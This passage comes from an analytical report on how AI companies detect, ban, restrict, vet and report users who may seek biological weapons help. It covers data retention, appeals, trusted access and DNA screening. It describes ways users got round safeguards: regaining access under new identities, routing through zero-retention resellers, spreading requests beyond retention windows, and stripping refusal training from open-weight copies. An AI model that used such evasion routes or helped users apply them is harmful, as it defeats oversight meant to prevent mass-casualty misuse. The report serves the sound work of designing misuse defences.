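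### Keeping the evidence

All of these methods need records. The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide the scientists' conversations. Its developers also used Claude outside that service, where they referred to academic researchers as customers. Anthropic might have learned much less about the platform if the developers had been more careful.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring organisations to let it keep their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Employees can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something. Anthropic logs each time they do. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged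 it or the law requires it to be kept.

The 30-day retention rule wouldn't have covered any of the five biology cases, because it applies only to Mythos-class models such as Fable 5 and the scientists used weaker ones. Thirty days is also short compared with a weapons project that takes months. If a user spread 50 questions evenly over six months, a reviewer would find only about eight of them in storage at any time, unless an earlier flag had preserved more.

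Many businesses objected to the rule, especially in regulated industries. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Customers will be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems will search it for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities, and send any warnings to the customer. Anthropic's staff won't have to review the warnings. The company plans to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until it is ready.

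A bank might investigate such a warning better than Anthropic could, because it knows its employees and can ask them what they were doing. The arrangement should work well against a stolen password or a dishonest employee, but it would work badly if the organisation itself were running a weapons programme, because the warning would go to the people responsible for it.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI had announced its own alternative, Private Safety Processing, a month earlier. The system is supposed to monitor conversations for safety without retaining customers' requests and answers. If it keeps no other record of a user's activity, it may block a dangerous request but leave investigators little to compare with the next one.

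### Coming back after a ban

Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden its users' locations. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

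Influence operations come back after being disrupted, too. OpenAI disrupted "Stop News" in 2024, but the operation later returned to ChatGPT and focused more on text. VIGINUM found that its use of AI-generated images had fallen drastically after Meta and OpenAI published reports about the operation. A detector for the old images would have become less useful, but OpenAI still recognised the operation, whose websites posed as the same news outlets as before.

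Nimmo and Hutchins count a returning group as a new operation if it has changed most of how it acquires and disguises its accounts and other assets. By that standard, an investigator who looked only at account details might have mistaken the chikungunya platform for a new one. Anthropic recognised it anyway but doesn't say how. The content of the work may have helped, since a platform's code and a scientist's research are harder to replace than an email address.

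A ban probably sets back a scientist less than it sets back a propagandist. If social media companies also remove the propagandist's accounts, the propagandist has to build a new audience. A scientist has no audience to lose and keeps every document and analysis that Claude has already produced.

### How far each method carries over

| Method | Carries over? | What it can do in biology | Main limit |
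|---|---|---|---|
| Account linking | Yes | Find accounts from the same farm or reseller | A shared supplier doesn't mean a shared purpose |
| Detecting breaches of access rules | Yes | Justify a ban without proof of intent | Misses lawful users with real affiliations |
| Storing conversations | Yes | Let investigators connect requests over time | Short storage periods and zero-retention services |
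| Summarising one user's history | Yes, but the published results are for computer use | Find a long project by one person | May lose important scientific details |
| Reading a whole history | In part | Reveal contradictions and changes in a project | Needs expert biologists, who may still be unable to judge intent |
| Sharing between companies | In part | Follow users who switch between models | Can spread false suspicions about scientists |
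| Outside tips | In part | Provide a starting point or independent evidence | Laboratory work leaves few public traces |
| Stage models | In part | Describe how users get access, hide and return | Leave out laboratory work and intent |
| Clustering conversations | In part | Find resellers and classifier errors | Can overlook a single user |
| Detecting coordination | No, for someone working alone | Find groups of connected accounts | One person may have only one account |
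| Matching a model's output to public posts | No, unless the work is published | Confirm who published a text | Weapons work can stay secret |
| Treating a hidden identity as proof of the offence | No | Show that a user is concealing something | Honest scientists also hide to get access |

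## What can a company do when it cannot tell?

A company can act on a small chance of serious harm before it knows what a user intends, as long as its response doesn't burden honest users too much.

### When to act on a suspicion

Let p be the probability that a user is harmful, M the cost of a miss (leaving a harmful user alone) and F the cost of a false alarm (acting against a harmless one). If the company does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. If it acts, and acting prevents all the harm, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

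p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the company should act when the probability of harm is above 1%.

F depends on the response. Suppose that a weapons developer whom the company leaves alone causes $100 million of damage on average, because there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model's help leads to a $1 trillion attack. An alarm from the invented weapons detector meant a probability of about 1 in 11,000, or 0.009%. With some equally invented costs for false alarms, the rule gives these results:

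| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Probability needed | Does one alarm justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the user to a weaker model | $100 | 0.0001% | Yes |
| Ban the user | $50,000 | 0.05% | No |
| Report the user to the police | $2 million | 2% | No |

The detector flagged about 100,000 harmless accounts along with nine harmful ones. Switching all the flagged users to a weaker model would cost $10 million and prevent $900 million of expected damage, so it is worth doing. Reporting them all to the police would cost $200 billion. Reporting a user makes sense only once the odds that the user is harmful reach about 1 in 50, so the company would need further evidence, beyond the detector's flag, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 220.

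A severe response is harder to justify when a mild one works well. The table compares each response with doing nothing, but if the weaker model already prevents 90% of the damage, a ban can prevent only the remaining $10 million, and the probability needed to justify it rises from 0.05% to about 0.5%.

M, the cost of a miss, is the least certain number. If a miss cost $1 million instead of $100 million, even switching the user to a weaker model would be justified only at a probability of at least 0.01%, which is slightly higher than the probability after one alarm. People who disagree about how much damage an AI model could lead to will therefore disagree about how to treat the same user, even if they agree on the evidence.

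### The cost of finding out late

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 explains why the company puts so much weight on missed threats in biology. It cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion in economic losses and damage to health. Defences against biological weapons are hard to build, and an attack might come with little warning. Anthropic also argues that society can't learn to handle rare catastrophes by responding to one after another, so the company tries to prevent them.

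The same document treats chemical weapons differently because Anthropic believes that attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give others a chance to stop them. There might be no such chance after the release of a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

Influence operations usually do their damage gradually. Suppose an operation would reach 1,000 new people a day for 100 days. If a company shuts it down after 60 days, the operation will have reached 60,000 people, but the other 40,000 will never see it. By contrast, if a company bans a weapons developer after the model has given the last piece of help they need, the ban prevents nothing.

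A company may still have time to act. Anthropic expects a novice to need help over weeks or months, so a detector that misses the first ten questions could still be useful if it catches the eleventh. But Anthropic says it isn't sure of this. A novice might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without asking the model anything more.

Propaganda can also do serious harm before a company detects it. A false story published the evening before an election may do all its damage in a day, and an operator who impersonates an activist in a private conversation can put someone in danger with a single message. These cases resemble bioweapon uplift more than a network of fake news sites does.

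In the same document, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", a judgment it reached before releasing the Fable models. Even a very low probability can justify a precaution with few drawbacks when M is large.

### Falling back to a weaker model

The mildest response to a suspicious request is to have a less capable model answer it, as happens for Fable 5 users. A virologist whose request triggers the classifier gets a somewhat worse answer but keeps the account and can still use it for other work. Anthropic doesn't have to accuse anyone, and the next request can go to Fable 5 again.

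A company can also apply this response to a person, as OpenAI does with stricter refusal training for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This burdens an innocent user more than a single fallback, since it may disrupt their work for weeks, but it is much easier to reverse than a ban.

How much harm a fallback prevents depends on the weaker model. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can, but Opus 5 still drafted the orthopoxvirus application. If companies keep upgrading their fallback models, suspicious users will get more help each time, unless the fallback model has strong safeguards of its own.

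### Bans and appeals

A ban does more than a restriction to stop a determined user, at least for a while, but it also does more harm to an innocent one. It also prevents the company from seeing what the user does next. If investigators suspect a weapons project but can't yet tell, they may learn more by restricting the account and continuing to watch it. Waiting is risky, though, because the user may get the help they need in the meantime.

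Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of appeals and one in 850 bans.

These figures look reassuring, but they say little about how often Anthropic bans the wrong person:

- Most banned users never appealed. Some of them were surely spammers with accounts to spare, but others may have been innocent people who didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble.
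- Anthropic decides the appeals itself, so an error that its reviewers repeat on appeal doesn't show up.
- The figures cover all of Anthropic's policies, including its ban on use from unsupported countries. If the company had banned 200 biologists and half of them were harmless, those 100 mistakes would make up only 0.007% of all bans.

Appeals may also work less well for biologists than for other users. If Anthropic mistakes someone for a scammer, they can show that their business is real. A virologist can prove where they work and what they have published, but not that nobody will ever use their results in a weapon. In the two toxin cases, an appeal on scientific grounds would not have addressed the reason for the bans, which was the researchers' location.

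### Reporting a user to the authorities

Companies routinely report some kinds of abuse. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic detects some of this material by hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. A match is strong evidence of an offence, whatever the user's reasons. No such list could exist for biology requests, because text that one person could misuse may be legal and useful for someone else.

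There is an argument for reporting biologists earlier than the table's $2 million cost for a false report would suggest. A company can report a user without deciding that they are guilty, because the report passes the question to people who can find out things the company can't, such as who funds a laboratory and what else is known about it. If investigators could check quietly and drop the matter when they found nothing, a false report might cost far less than $2 million.

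A company that reports a scientist to the authorities can't control what happens next. An innocent scientist might lose a visa, a security clearance or a job. If the company sent many weak reports, the authorities would learn to ignore it. It also isn't obvious which government to tell. If the scientist works at a state institute, the local police answer to the same state, but reporting to a rival government makes the company a source of intelligence for that government.

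### The Tumbler Ridge account

A case of ordinary violence shows how hard this threshold is to set. In February 2026 an attacker killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. News outlets reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in 2025 because of violent conversations. OpenAI had considered telling the police but decided that the account didn't show a credible and imminent risk.

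In hindsight, a report would clearly have been worth making. But OpenAI had to decide without knowing what the user would do, and it has presumably banned other people who had similar conversations and never hurt anyone. Whether reporting such users is worthwhile depends heavily on how many of them are harmless. Suppose that one in 1,000 goes on to commit an attack that does $100 million of damage, and that a report to the police would prevent one attack in five. Each report would then prevent $20,000 of damage on average. Reporting all 1,000 users would be worthwhile if a false report cost less than that, as it might if an officer only visited the user, but not if the police often arrested people or searched their homes.

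The attack is therefore a good reason to ask whether OpenAI's threshold was too high, but one case can't show where it should be. Working that out would require knowing how many similar accounts the company had closed and what their users did afterwards.

The standard of imminent risk would also work badly for biology. Someone who threatens to shoot people may be able to do it the same day, while a biological weapons project may take months. If a company waited until an attack was imminent, the user might already have all the help they needed. OpenAI's separate standard for biology, which calls for a report only in egregious cases, avoids this problem. But the case of a careful scientist who never mentions a weapon might never seem egregious.

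### Checking people before they ask

Trusted access makes these decisions somewhat easier. The company blocks dual-use biology for the general public and asks scientists who need it to apply. A false alarm then does less harm to an honest biologist, who has a way to get the blocked help. The company also learns things about applicants that it couldn't learn from their requests.

Anthropic exempted some users from its real-time classifiers before it set up its current programme. In February 2026, it allowed one major life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions. A few hundred other users also had exemptions, as did government users with US security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has given exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who can show that they need one, rather than to everyone who works there. It reviews the organisation's security and considers whether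 the organisation's work could substantially increase the risk of harm.

The newer Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals more permissive biology safeguards on some of Anthropic's models and leaves the other safeguards in place. These models include Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company developed access to Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. Only a set of US organisations could use the model then, but Anthropic planned to add more in the US and abroad.

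Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which introduces a later model, invites life science researchers to apply to the programme. The 30-day retention rule applies to this model by default. Anthropic's published descriptions give less detail about what the programme checks than OpenAI's application form does.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations, not to individuals acting for themselves. An applicant has to provide:

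- a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply for the organisation
- a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission
- any further documents OpenAI asks for, both before approval and afterwards

An approved organisation may use the models only for the work described in its application, which can include developing vaccines, analysing biological data or teaching under supervision. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest employees (such as regular reviews of who has access) and a named person to oversee them. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI offers its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, through a separate application.

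OpenAI relies on the applicant's word for many of these conditions. It can confirm that a university exists and employs a certain scientist, but would find it much harder to confirm that the university reviews access as often as it promises. The 24-hour rule helps only if the organisation notices the misuse and is willing to report it.

The stated purpose may be the most useful part of the application, because investigators can compare later requests with it. If a group approved for cancer research starts asking how to alter a respiratory virus, a reviewer can ask why. Without the application, the same questions would look like ordinary virology. Research does change direction for good reasons, so the mismatch calls for an explanation but doesn't prove misuse.

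*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues more broadly for combining identity checks with monitoring. The model is banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify customers when they open an account, and banks then monitor for suspicious transactions. Both are needed because identity checks alone would miss a scientist who gradually turns to misuse, and monitoring alone might reveal misuse without showing who was responsible. The first of the proposal's three tiers establishes a researcher's identity and makes an institution accountable for them. The other two screen the AI model's answers and look for patterns in the researcher's behaviour.

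To avoid new bureaucracy, *Know Your Scientist* proposes building on the vetting that research institutions already do when they hire and train scientists and review the safety and ethics of their work. This is sensible for an ordinary university but not for a state laboratory with a secret weapons programme. The AI company would therefore have to judge the institution too, and might depend on governments to do so.

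### Who is left out

A university can appoint someone to oversee access and separate the duties of its privileged users, but a three-person laboratory may not be able to, and a biologist who works alone has no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can hinder researchers with beneficial aims. A small laboratory could therefore do the same work as a large one and get less help with it.

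Anthropic's description of trusted access to Mythos 5.1 mentions vetted individuals as well as organisations, which could leave room for independent scientists. A university or scientific society could also vouch for small laboratories in its field and supervise their use, so they wouldn't each have to build their own controls. This would need funding, and the university or society would become responsible for people it didn't employ.

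The scientists in Anthropic's five cases couldn't have applied for trusted access instead of hiding their location, because Claude isn't available in their countries. As long as honest researchers in those countries have no lawful route to the best models, some will keep using covert resellers, and weapons scientists will be able to hide among them. Opening a lawful route would make a hidden location more suspicious, but it would also give more help to scientists whose governments might later use their work in a weapon. Anthropic evidently considers that risk too high for now.

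### Insiders with valid credentials

Checking credentials doesn't help much against someone whose credentials are real. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before any trial. Someone in that position could have met most of the conditions for trusted access.

Anthropic considers it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would exploit an exemption for trusted customers, either by getting approved or by stealing a customer's access key. It monitors how these customers use its models, searches for leaked keys and sets security requirements. It expects to grant more exemptions over time, so these checks will have to improve to keep the total risk from growing.

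Vetting can greatly reduce the risk without making it small. Suppose the 10,000 specialists and ten weapons developers from the earlier example all apply. If the company admits 95% of the honest scientists and 20% of the weapons developers, it will have 9,500 honest users and two dangerous ones. The share of dangerous users falls from about 0.1% to about 0.02%, but those two now have a more capable model with fewer safeguards. If that made each of them more than five times as dangerous as before, the programme would increase the total risk.

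The company therefore needs to monitor trusted users more closely than the general public. This is easier than monitoring everyone, because there are far fewer trusted users and the company knows who they are and what they are supposed to be doing.

### Models that nobody monitors

These responses work only if a company runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Nobody else sees that person's requests, so the developer can't switch a suspicious user to a weaker model, ban them or look through their history. Users can also alter their copies to remove the training that makes a model refuse. The same problem would arise if a thief published a company's secret weights, a possibility Anthropic lists among the ways an attacker might get help without its safeguards.

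Open-weight models reduce the benefit of blocking someone on a monitored service. If a blocked user could get 90% as much help from a model on their own computer, switching them to a weaker model or banning them would prevent only a tenth of the damage. In the invented example, M would fall from $100 million to $10 million. The probability needed to justify a ban would rise to about 0.5%. The probability needed to justify a switch to a weaker model would still be only 0.001%, which is lower than the probability after one alarm.

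A ban only cuts off access to one company's models, but authorities who receive a report may be able to stop a weapons developer whichever model that person uses. The availability of other models is therefore a good argument against banning large numbers of biologists on weak evidence, but a poor reason not to investigate the strongest cases.

The strength of the argument depends on how far open models lag behind monitored ones. If the best monitored model can do important things that no open model can, controlling access to it gives other defences time to improve, even if the advantage lasts only a year. If the gap closes, vetting mostly burdens honest scientists, while a weapons developer can avoid it by downloading an open model.

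### A second place to look

A weapons developer who avoids every monitored model may still have to buy materials. Many biology projects use synthetic DNA, which specialised firms make to order. Some of these firms compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening happens when a plan turns into laboratory work, and it applies whether the customer's advice came from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

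Screening also gives investigators evidence that AI companies lack. Someone may ask about a virus out of curiosity, but an order for part of its genome suggests that the buyer intends to do an experiment. If a supplier and an AI company both flagged the same person, the two warnings together could justify a response that neither would justify alone, provided that the organisations had a lawful way to compare what they knew.

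Screening can't establish a customer's intent either, since a vaccine laboratory may order the same sequence as a weapons laboratory. It also doesn't cover every supplier or project. A group that already has samples of a virus, as the avian influenza researcher's group may have had, might not need to order the dangerous part.
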